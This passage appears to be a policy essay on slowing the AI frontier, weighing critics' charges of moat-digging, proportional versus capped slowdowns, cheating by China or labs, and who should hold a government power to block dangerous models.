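Many critics suspect that the labs want to restrain their competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which says the companies sought a broad exemption, although Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls it convenient that Amodei's fears would crush his competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that his company is currently winning the race.

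The critics have a point about some rules. If every lab cuts its capability research by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead, and in Gan's model each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same. Under a limit on capability, the leader reaches the limit first and waits while the others catch up. A lab that mainly wanted to protect its lead should therefore prefer the proportional cut, so its choice between the two would be evidence of its motives. Legislators could also protect small companies by applying expensive requirements, such as embedded evaluators, only to developers above some level of capability or computing power.

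None of this requires the public to trust the labs. Karpf argues that the labs should not police themselves and that regulation shapes a market's incentives. A government that shares his suspicion of Amodei can still adopt a rule that Amodei supports.

### China and the problem of cheating

The White House resists limits mainly on the grounds that China would not observe them. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in the same week as the accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The White House has nevertheless taken steps, which Amodei welcomes, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not limit AI development.

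*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recalls that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in 2024 that the United States race ahead, then "cash in" some of its lead for extra work on alignment and negotiate from strength. If China's progress does not depend on America's, a six-month lead allows at most six months of delay, whether the American labs stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. The leading Chinese open models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a year's delay would probably use up the whole lead. The plan also assumes that the government will choose to use the lead this way, which the paper warns could be difficult.

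Amodei would lengthen the American lead by keeping export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. The two policies are compatible, because a country with fewer chips has more reason to accept a common limit. But combining them may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants dominance rather than safety. A short domestic slowdown is easier to defend because it does not need China's consent, and Chinese developers would also slow down a little to the extent that they learn from American models.

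Verification is difficult at home as well as abroad. A lab could hide a training run, disguise capability research as safety work or keep its best model from the evaluators. But imperfect monitoring can be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint survives if rivals detect cheating before the cheater can build a decisive lead. Large training runs use enormous numbers of chips and many employees, so hiding one for long is risky. Secret improvements to algorithms are harder to detect, and they become more dangerous if AI can make them quickly with few people involved.

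### Who would hold the brake

A government that can stop any AI model has great power over some of the country's most valuable companies. Amodei asked for roughly this power in June, writing that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Basu describes him as a bogeyman of Trump's movement, so a president could plausibly use such a power against Anthropic and spare a friendlier company with a more dangerous model.

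Legislators could reduce that danger by giving the power to an agency that applies published criteria, and by letting companies appeal to the courts. But appeals take time, and a regulator that must win one before it can stop a model may act too late. An emergency power that lapses after a few weeks unless a judge renews it would be a reasonable compromise.

Leaving the decision to the labs would also concentrate power. A handful of executives would together decide how quickly the rest of the world gets a technology that might cure diseases or destroy jobs, and voters could not remove them. An unrestrained race carries the same risk, because if AI does come to improve itself, the winner might end up with more power than any regulator could take back.
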